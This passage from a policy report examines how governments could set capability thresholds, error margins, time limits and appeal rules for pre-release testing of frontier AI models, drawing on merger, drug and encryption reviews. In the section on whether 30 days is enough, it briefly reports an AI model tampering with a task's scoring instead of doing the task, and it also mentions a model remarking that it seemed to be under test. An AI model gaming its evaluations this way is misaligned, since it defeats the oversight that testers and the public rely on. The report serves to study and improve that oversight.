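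For each of these risks, the developer defines its own tiers. Each tier must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the current model's level. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertain tests and later gains in capability. It sends this framework to the Commission's AI Office and also sends a report on each model, normally before putting that model on the market.

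A developer under the code knows its thresholds because it chose them, but it is less sure whether the AI Office will accept them. Suppose one company sets its cyber threshold at a complete attack on a well-defended network, while another sets it at finding a single serious flaw. The same model could be acceptable at the first company and unacceptable at the second. If the AI Office later decides that the first company's more permissive threshold was unreasonable, that company will have planned its release around a threshold that is no longer valid.

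This arrangement suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right thresholds. Developers can choose a measure that fits their model, and officials can compare several approaches before settling on one. But developers have a commercial reason to choose lenient thresholds. The AI Office can push back now that it can impose fines, but developers can predict its objections only if it publicly explains which thresholds it has rejected and why.

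China and the EU divide the work of testing in nearly opposite ways. Chinese authorities set the pass mark, let the company write its own questions, and then test the model themselves. European developers write both the test and the pass mark, then defend them. In both cases, developers can read the published document and still be unsure how officials will judge the result.

### Why a threshold needs an error margin

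Even a precise threshold is hard to apply when testers make only a few attempts. UK AISI saw one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. Under a rule that treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds more than half the time, the earlier version would seem to be below the threshold and the later one above it.

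Ten attempts are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of a small sample, runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from about 26% to 88% for the later one. Both ranges include 50%, so either version's true success rate could be above or below that line. The improvement could also be luck, since two versions that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes out of ten in about a quarter of comparisons.

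More attempts narrow the range. For a model that succeeds at a rate *p* in *n* independent attempts, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

Measuring a rate of 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attempts. Measuring it to within five points takes about 384, four times as many. Running that many is expensive when each attempt is a long attack on a large simulated network, and it may not fit into a short review.

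The government also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. It could, for example, call a model dangerous only if the whole 95% interval lies above 50%, and safe only if the whole interval lies below.

| Attempts | Successes needed to show the model is below the line | Successes that leave the result uncertain | Successes needed to show it is above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 or 10 |
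| 96 | 37 or fewer | 38 to 58 | 59 or more |

If the threshold is a 50% success rate, a model whose true rate is 30% will get an uncertain result about 85% of the time with ten attempts. With 96 attempts, testers will correctly place it below the threshold about 97% of the time. A developer that knows only the threshold might expect such a model to pass comfortably. To forecast the result, the developer also needs to know the number of attempts and what the government does when the result is uncertain.

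If testers make only a few attempts, they will pass many dangerous models if the rules approve those with uncertain results, or delay many harmless ones if the rules make those models wait. Testers can instead make more attempts whenever the first result is uncertain. The rules should then set the maximum number of attempts in advance, as with retests of updated models, and require stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks.

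Chance matters much less in China's test because the samples are larger. On a single sample of 1,000 questions, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 91% will reach the 90% mark about seven times out of eight, while one with a true rate of 89% will reach it about one time in six. A company that wants to be nearly sure of passing can aim for 92% or 93%.

These calculations account only for chance variation from repeating attempts or sampling questions. A hundred attempts on one network will give a precise result for that network but little evidence about others. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that broadening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, adds many more sources of variation. Testers should therefore use several networks and include the differences between them in the published margin.

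The EU's road test for cars has a public allowance for error. Diesel cars may emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory. On the road, new models could at first emit 2.1 times that amount (168 milligrams), partly to give makers time to adapt. In January 2020 the factor fell to 1.43 (about 114 milligrams), with the extra 43% covering the uncertainty of portable equipment. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the original factors as a weakening of the law. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue. An allowance for error can become a looser limit, and the cities could object to this one because it was public.

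### What the Federation of American Scientists would publish

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, proposes changes to the American system. Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the classified standards and decides which models meet them. Developers can't see what the government is testing or check whether it treats companies alike. Liu argues that this gives them less reason to take part in a voluntary programme.

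Her main proposal is to hand the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These nonprofits already do classified work for the government, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would test models against the classified benchmarks and report to the Defense Department, but the NSA Director would still make the final decision.

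The research centre would describe its methods and the model's limitations, and report for each standard that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The last result would let testers admit that ten attempts had been inconclusive. But the Federation does not propose a rule for what happens after an undetermined result, so the developer would still have to wait for the Director's judgement.

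The memo would make public only the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would draft them and take public comments. An organisation might have to show that it does important work in critical infrastructure, can protect the model, will log its use, and would bring a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. Being a customer of the developer would not be enough. Liu points to an earlier government cybersecurity partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which never published clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and an official advisory committee later urged the government to explain how others could join.

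Published criteria would help a hospital group or power company work out whether it might qualify, and help a developer predict whom it will be allowed to supply first. Liu wanted the criteria in place before the government chose any partners, but by October that was no longer possible because officials had been clearing partners since June.

The memo deals mainly with whether people can trust the government's verdict, and its proposals would do less to help a developer predict its test result. Independent testers could catch mistakes and apply the benchmarks more consistently, but the benchmarks and the threshold would stay classified.

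### How much to publish

The evidence supports publishing the risk areas, the general threat scenarios, the threshold and most of the test method. The threshold should come with an error margin and a rule for uncertain results. Publishing a few retired tasks would help developers check that they have understood the rest. Testers should withhold the tasks they still use, along with the answers, the test networks, the scoring software, any jailbreaks that still work, and scenario details that come from intelligence.

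The best support for publishing criteria without giving away the test comes from car emissions rules. After Volkswagen's fraud, regulators tightened the rules by varying the tests and adding later checks, while keeping the limits public. No foreign government gains from knowing an exhaust limit, but one might gain from knowing a threshold for hacking ability. The argument for publishing such a threshold rests on analogy, because no government described here has published one and then seen what attackers did with it.

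Officials who want to publish less could reply that publishing a cyber threshold carries risks that car regulators don't face. A hostile state could use the threshold as a target for its own models, and a developer could stop just short of it. These officials might prefer to describe the threshold in words and give the exact score only to developers that sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already publishes its cyber levels in words, so a government would struggle to argue that doing the same is dangerous. Sharing the score privately would give developers that sign most of what they need, but it would leave out new companies that have not yet signed, unless the government offered the agreement to any developer planning a model above the published screen.

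Others want more published. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares AI testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can later examine. Someone who sees only the criteria can't check whether secret tasks measure them. For example, a testing body that used outdated software for all its hacking tasks could publish an excellent method and still produce misleading scores.

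Independent experts with security clearance could check the current tasks, as the research centres would under Liu's plan. The testing body could also release most tasks after a fixed period, perhaps two years, so that anyone could examine its past verdicts. Hacking tasks become much less dangerous once software makers fix the flaws involved. Biological tasks may stay dangerous for decades, so the public would have to keep relying on the cleared experts for those.

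## Setting the time limit and what happens when it ends

A developer that can estimate how its model will score still needs to know when it will get the result. Executive Order 14409 lets the government have a covered model for up to 30 days. But as De Mooy observes, the handling of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when that period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it ends.

### How a 30-day limit can last 86 days

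In this invented case, a developer gives notice and hands over its model on 1 March. The testers ask for two missing documents and accept the file as complete on 11 March. The model doesn't run properly on their secure computers until 18 March. Ten days later, they send a question and pause the time limit until the developer answers. Near the end of the limit, they use their right to one extension.

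| Event | Date | If the rules recognise it, the review ends on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gives notice and hands over the model | 1 March | 31 March |
| Testers accept the file as complete | 11 March | 10 April |
| Model runs on the testers' computers | 18 March | 17 April |
| Testers wait for an answer | 28 March to 6 April | 26 April |
| Testers extend the review by 30 days | Late April | 26 May |

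The developer waits 86 days even though nobody has broken the 30-day limit. If the rules count working days, the 30-day period alone lasts six weeks.

Starting the time limit at notice lets the developer work out the deadline, but it also lets a careless developer submit an incomplete file and use up the testers' time. Starting it when the file is complete prevents that, but testers can then delay the start by asking for one more document. To reduce such delays, a government can publish a list of what the file must contain and give testers, say, five working days to name anything missing. After that, the file counts as complete.

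Working access suits AI better than either, because testers can do little with a model that won't run. But either side can cause the failure, since the developer may send a faulty copy or the government may not have enough secure computers. Staffing can cause delays too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to obtain or maintain security clearances so that their staff can deal with classified evaluations. If the developer has delivered a working model and the government isn't ready, the days should count against the government.

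For the same reason, the clock should pause only while testers are waiting for something they need in order to continue and that only the developer can supply. Otherwise, they could gain an extra week by asking a minor question on day 29. Repairs made during the review, such as strengthening a filter, should be handled separately. Restarting the clock after a repair would tempt the developer to put it off until the review is over, but letting the clock run may leave testers only two days to attack the new version. A fixed extension of perhaps seven days, for safeguard tests only, would avoid both problems.

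The rules have to specify who can extend a review, on what grounds and how often. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days for a review, with a possible extension of 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend a review only once. A developer that has to meet an announced release date would therefore plan for 60 days.

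### How long evaluations have taken

Few testers publish how long they had with a model, and most available figures come from private evaluators. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

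Later cases fall between those extremes. Two nonprofit evaluators appear in the table below. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, and Apollo Research looks for deception.

| Evaluator | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Access about three weeks before release |
| METR | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Access about four weeks before release |
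| Apollo Research | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Access 12 days before release |
| SecureBio | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four business days for the assessment |

These figures measure different things, since access before release may include days when the evaluator was fixing its setup or waiting for a newer version. They also don't show whether the time was enough. Apollo decided it could learn little about Opus 4.6 without much more work, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

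Governments have disclosed less. When UK AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they reported having limited time and finite resources but did not say how many days they had. CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, about 40 days after the newest was released. That period included writing a public report, so CAISI could presumably give a developer a private answer sooner.

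### Whether 30 days is enough

According to evaluators' voluntary standard, an assessment often needs 20 business days or more. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so a 30-day limit leaves only two days to deal with any problems.

Cyber tests mostly use machine time, so a government can shorten them by spending more on machines. If one attack on a simulated network takes 20 hours and the testers can run eight networks at once, 96 attempts take ten days. The 384 attempts needed for a more precise result would take 40 days, or ten days with 32 networks. People still have to read the logs afterwards. METR found that o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring of a task instead of doing it, which an automatic score would have counted as success.

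Testers can ask a model hundreds of biology questions in a few days. Finding out whether the model helps a beginner in a laboratory takes far longer, because beginners have to do the experiments. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 people from June to August 2025. Such trials cannot fit in a 30-day review, but testers can run them on earlier models, outside any review, and use the results to interpret the quick tests.

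Tests of autonomy are the hardest to fit within the time limit. If a model needs ten days for one attempt at a long project, testers can run many copies at once, but if a fault in their setup spoils the first round, they have time for only two more.

Thirty days is probably enough for prepared testers to run existing tests on a new model. It is too short to invent a test when the model does something unexpected, which is when a review matters most. Early access to partly trained versions would help, provided the testers repeat the important tests on the final version.

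### Release allowed, release barred, or no effect

A default rule determines what happens if the limit passes without a decision. The simplest default allows the developer to release its model. The opposite default prohibits release, as with a new drug, which a company can't sell merely because the reviewer is late. A deadline can also have no legal effect, as in the voluntary American framework, where the developer is free to release at any time and the government may still object afterwards.

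OpenAI proposes the first kind for the mandatory CAISI evaluations it recommends. If CAISI missed the statutory time limit because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy its model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't say how many days the limit should be or when it should start. It also doesn't address delays that developers cause, and "other constraints" could be read to cover a week lost because the developer supplied a faulty copy of the model.

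The default would fit oddly with OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated systems. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could sell its model to the public but not to the government, unless another recognised evaluator had examined it.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes the main objection in a close reading of OpenAI's proposal. An evaluator with too few staff will miss its deadlines, so the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI could not block a release under the plan even if it finished on time. Khan describes it as in effect a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) attached to a duty to disclose. An unfinished evaluation would weaken that duty too, because it would leave fewer findings to disclose. Developers would remain liable for severe harm, but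 Khan points out that liability doesn't undo a catastrophe.

Without a default, however, the evaluator loses nothing by delaying. An official who clears a model that later causes harm can expect an investigation, while one who holds back a harmless model for another month will hear complaints from its developer and perhaps nobody else. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design has a legitimate purpose, which is to prevent a single government censor from blocking a company's access to its customers.

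The default determines what happens when an evaluator cannot keep up with submissions. Suppose an evaluator can complete 12 reviews a year but receives 15 models. If release is allowed when the time limit expires, three models a year reach the public without a full review. If release is barred, the queue grows by three models a year. After two years the backlog is six models, and because each review takes a month, a developer that submits a model then waits an extra six months.

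Khan suggests funding the evaluator in line with its workload, or replacing automatic release with an extension of limited length. An extension would work well if too many models arrived at once, but if the evaluator were permanently short of capacity, it would only postpone the choice. The American AI Security Act combines an extension with automatic release. The NSA could take a second 30 days, but the developer could then release the model even if the government had not finished.

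S. 2938, a bill in the US Senate, comes closer to barring release. It would prohibit developers from deploying a covered system without complying with an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the ban includes open-source release and calls the fine high enough to affect even the largest companies. Whether it is high enough depends on how far above the minimum a court would go, because $1 million is only 1% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year.

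The ban in S. 2938 also depends on whether the developer has complied, which means taking part and handing over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that had supplied everything but was still waiting for a result could argue that it was free to release its model.

The better default probably depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if testers find a danger in the sixth week, so allowing release when the time limit expires risks a few weeks of exposure. An open-weight release is permanent, so the rules could bar release of those models for one further period and then require the government to go to court if it wanted more time. Open-weight developers would fairly complain that they have to wait longer than their competitors for the same overworked testers.

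### What companies do after 30 days in a merger review

For decades, American merger review has let companies go ahead by default when the time limit ends. Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the government often sued only after two companies had merged, and separating them could take years. Under the Act, companies planning a large enough deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. For most deals, the waiting period starts when the agencies have complete filings from both companies.

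If the agencies do nothing, the companies can close the deal when the period ends. If an agency has doubts, it can ask for more information before the 30 days are over, which is known as a second request. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, so its length depends largely on how quickly they produce the documents. After that, the companies may close the deal unless the agency persuades a court to stop them.

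The agencies send a second request in only two or three of every hundred deals. In the rest, the 30-day limit is a good guide to how long a review takes. Companies that get a second request may spend months collecting documents, and many also sign a timing agreement, promising to wait another 60 or 90 days so that the agency doesn't have to rush to court. For these deals, the whole process often takes about a year.

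A testing regime covers frontier models because they are unusual, so they would probably resemble the few mergers that get extended reviews. A government that copied the merger rules might publish a 30-day limit and then extend most reviews. It would also need to publish the length of extended reviews and limit the information it could ask for.

Overload has also been a problem in merger review. When filings surged in 2021, the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting period was about to end, warning that its investigation remained open and that they would close the deal at their own risk. The companies could still close on schedule, but with less assurance than the end of the waiting period normally gave them.

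That assurance was never complete, because the end of the waiting period is not an approval. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and allowed them to close in 2012 and 2014. It sued Facebook over both in 2020 and lost in 2025. A testing body could likewise let a release go ahead on day 31, then finish its tests and act on what it finds. The developer would have a firm launch date but might still have to withdraw the model later.

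### Outcomes, reasons and appeal

A date for the decision is of limited use if the decision can be anything. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways:

- The developer may proceed.
- The developer may proceed under conditions.
- The developer may release the model only to limited groups.
- The developer must wait for a fixed period while testers gather more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a legal power that it names.

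The government would have to give written reasons, based on published standards, for any decision it made. If it had not decided by the deadline, the developer could release the model. Officials who still wanted to restrict the model would need to name their legal authority and state their grounds.

The fourth outcome covers inconclusive results, such as five successes in ten attempts. It is also the easiest to abuse, because more evidence is nearly always useful. De Mooy's requirement that the delay be bounded helps, but the rules would also have to prevent officials from ordering one delay after another.

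A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy would have officials explain their evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions for national security, and tell the developer how it could get a restriction lifted. Anthropic had no such explanation when it suspended Fable 5 in June. Appeals also need a deadline, because a six-month appeal is little use to a company whose model may lead the field for three months.

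For everyone else, De Mooy proposes prompt public notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Officials would have to log extensions publicly and notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report. The yearly figures would not help attackers, and after a year or two they would give new developers a better basis for planning than the official time limit.

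A testing regime needs more procedure if its evaluator can block a release. CAISI and UK AISI only advise, so if they run late, the developer goes without advice and the public goes without a warning, but nobody needs an appeal process. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so the NSA's advice could act as a veto. A recommendation to "reduce cyber capability", with no figure attached, could hold up a model indefinitely.

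Anthropic suggests a way for lawmakers to let an agency act quickly while leaving the final decision to the courts. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could also challenge an agency's remedies through faster judicial review.

The EU's AI Act does not tie a review deadline to a model's release. The AI Office can evaluate a model while the provider is selling it, so an unfinished evaluation does not delay the launch. Before requesting access, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It can then appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If they find a serious risk, the Commission may discuss commitments with the provider and make them binding before using its stronger powers.

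When an evaluation ends, the Act normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before authorities take a measure against it, unless the matter is too urgent. This right comes from an older EU law on product safety. A provider can choose its own launch date, but because the evaluation has no time limit, the provider may not know for months afterwards whether it will have to change the product.

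### What Congress might fix

The American AI Security Act is the clearest attempt in Congress to set a time limit for reviews, at 30 days. Developers would give the NSA access before a model's first release and again after substantial modifications, and the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and would have to decide what starts and pauses the 30 days. In December 2026 the bill was with two House committees.

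A better-known proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have relied mainly on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. The draft's first title covers CAISI and the rules for frontier developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

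Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to continually assess their risk management. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies this duty to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

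The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Since the verifiers work continuously, a developer would not have to wait for a review to end before each launch. But it would need to know when an emergency order was likely, and the bill's definitions are of limited help. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years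 away.

A draft bill backed by Anthropic would be narrower. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, describes similar limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion and the same 72 hours for evaluators to report. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model. A developer would hear the government's case before losing its product for long, though a judge might act too slowly in a fast-moving emergency.

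The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies after release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not determine how long a government may test a model before launch.

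None of these bills had become law by early December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation, including $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress met on 3 January. But a week later, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline would let states keep stricter rules, whereas the bill as introduced would bar them from adding new duties in the areas it covers.

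Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats hold majorities in both chambers, and a Republican president can veto whatever passes. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created a Commerce Department office to review frontier models before deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

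## Keeping to the timetable: staff, money and the quality of review

If a law gives a testing body 30 days to finish a review, the body needs enough staff to meet that deadline. The FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines for more than 30 years, and researchers have studied how those deadlines affected the speed and quality of its decisions.

### What drug companies pay for

At the start of the 1990s, companies often waited two or three years for the FDA to approve a new drug, and the agency was short of reviewers. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to the FDA. The agency spends the money on reviewing drugs and in return commits to review goals. The fee for an application that relies on clinical trials is now more than $4 million.

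Congress renews the bargain every five years. The FDA first works out new goals in discussions with the drug industry, patients, consumer groups and health professionals. The current goals run until September 2027.

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to act on 90% of applications within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority. The clock starts after a 60-day period in which the agency decides whether the application is complete enough to review, so a company waits about 12 months from the day it applies, or about 8 with priority. For other new drug applications, such as a new form of an existing drug, the clock starts when the FDA receives the application.

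According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met all ten of its review goals for submissions received in fiscal year 2024. The results for original applications were as follows:

| Type of application | Goal | Decided on time |
|---|---|---|
| New active ingredient or biological product, priority | 6 months after the 60-day check | 38 of 40 |
| New active ingredient or biological product, standard | 10 months after the 60-day check | 27 of 29 |
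| Other new drug, priority | 6 months after arrival | 9 of 9 |
| Other new drug, standard | 10 months after arrival | 46 of 47 |

At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the agency was meeting eight of the ten goals. Each of the two shortfalls came from a single late decision in a small group of decisions.

To meet a goal, the FDA only has to make a decision, which may be a letter listing what is wrong with the application. In the first round, the agency approved 76% of the priority applications filed in 2024 and 68% of the standard ones. A company can therefore be about 95% sure of when it will hear, but much less sure of approval. A revised application gets a new goal of two or six months.

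Reviews became faster after 1992, with the average falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA lost thousands of staff in 2025, but median review times still matched the goals that year, according to Silverman's *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (2026). The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) cites an analysis of all 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their commitments.

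The FDA showed some signs of strain in the third quarter of 2025, when its share of missed drug deadlines rose to 11%, from an average of 4%, according to an investment bank's analysis cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025).

The fees paid for reviewers and the goals set their deadlines, so it is hard to tell which made reviews faster. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of staff mattered most, whoever paid for them. If they are right, a law that gave AI testers a deadline but no money for staff would leave out the more important of the two measures.

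### Whether deadlines lower the quality of review

A reviewer who runs out of time may approve a drug despite unresolved doubts. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for signs of this in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used the approval times of all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare the timing of decisions before and after the deadlines began.

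The deadlines caused approvals to bunch in the last weeks before they fell due, which had not happened before 1992. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with drugs approved at other times. Manufacturers were also more likely to stop selling one or more forms of these drugs.

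The estimates were imprecise because drug withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the central estimate would imply about 10 in 100 for those approved near the deadline, with a range of 3 to 36.

FDA staff objected in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors about which drugs the agency had approved just before a deadline, and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference in safety. The researchers corrected their data, repeated the analysis and reported that drugs approved just before the deadline still had more safety problems.

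Later studies support the association. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and a separate team studied 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved close to the deadline had later safety events at nearly twice the rate of other products. But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so quick review was not in itself associated with more safety events.

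These results have two possible explanations. Reviewers may rush as the deadline approaches and miss problems. Or drugs with worrying data may take longer to review, so that more of them are still undecided near the deadline. Those drugs would have had more safety problems under any timetable. The 2012 study found some evidence of rushing in the records of FDA advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

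The evidence is therefore stronger for the bunching and the higher rate of later problems than for the claim that deadlines cause those problems. None of these studies shows that patients were worse off overall, since faster approval also gave sick people useful drugs sooner.

AI testers would probably also make many of their decisions in the last few days before a deadline. A tester with an odd, unexplained result on day 29 would have to clear the model, report a danger that might not exist, or ask for more time. The FDA can take longer on some applications because it promises to meet its goals for only 90% of them, and KFF Health News notes that no law requires it to meet those goals. A body that tested 30 models a year under a similar promise could be late with three. It could also record when it finished each review and any serious problem found afterwards, so that researchers could check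 whether decisions made just before the deadline were worse.

### Public standards, private laboratories and a long queue

Encryption products show that published criteria don't guarantee a predictable date. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as the software in a phone or a chip in a disk drive. Modules that US federal agencies use to protect sensitive information must meet a public standard called FIPS 140. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, runs the validation programme jointly with Canada's cyber security agency.

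The company hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against published requirements (NIST, 2016). Government staff then review the laboratory's report. Because the requirements are published, a company can run much of the test itself and be fairly confident of the result before it applies.

The problem has been the wait for the government's review. NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in 2022. By February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under the standard's current version, which opened for submissions in 2022, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In October 2025 Jason Lawlor of Lightship Security, a testing laboratory, estimated that testing took two to four months and the queue another 13 to 15 months. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025), he counted 23 laboratories worldwide but only about 15 people in the government programme.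 The programme had 236 modules in process and had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the 236 modules would take more than five years.

Two modules tracked on the website sec-certs spent far more time waiting than under review. The site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records 250 days of waiting, 50 days of review and 40 days in which the laboratory answered comments. A TuxCare module waited 207 days and then received comments after two days of review.

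NIST tried several remedies:

- In February 2024 it offered provisional validation to modules submitted before that year. Lawlor says this did little to shorten the wait.
- It planned to examine only some parts of simpler modules, such as basic software.
- It began to automate the work. Reviewers had been reading hundreds of pages of documents that a computer could not search. In April 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft system in which laboratories would submit test evidence in a standard format.

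These efforts seem to have helped. NIST officials said in early 2026 that they had cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). The last 30 validations still took an average of 348 days. David Hawes, the programme's manager, said it had made this progress "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed.

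The queue then grew again before it shrank. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, reported 285 modules in review. Certificates under the older version of the standard were to expire in September, which gave companies a reason to submit replacements. FedRAMP let cloud companies still waiting for a new certificate use either the unvalidated replacement or the module with the expired certificate, if they recorded the risk.

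On 24 November, NIST's *Modules in Process List* showed 182 modules. Only 12 were waiting for review to begin, and eight of those had joined the queue within the previous four weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. The list doesn't include the reason, but NIST won't start a review until the laboratory has paid a fee, so the delay could be due to either NIST or the applicants.

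A company that applies now will probably wait less than before for its review to start, but the whole process still takes months. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected validation before the end of the year, according to Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. Six months after submission, its laboratory and the government were still resolving comments. Laboratories account for some of the delay, since about 50 modules on the November list were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments.

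An AI regime could have the same problem. If private evaluators tested every model promptly but the government had too few officials to review their reports, developers would still have to wait. A government that uses private evaluators therefore has to decide how much of their work to check, and hire enough people to check it.

### CAISI's staff and budget

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reports. The fees for three drug applications would exceed that. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre has also lost staff, though the Associated Press does not give a number. NIST has lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office in 2025, according to CyberScoop.

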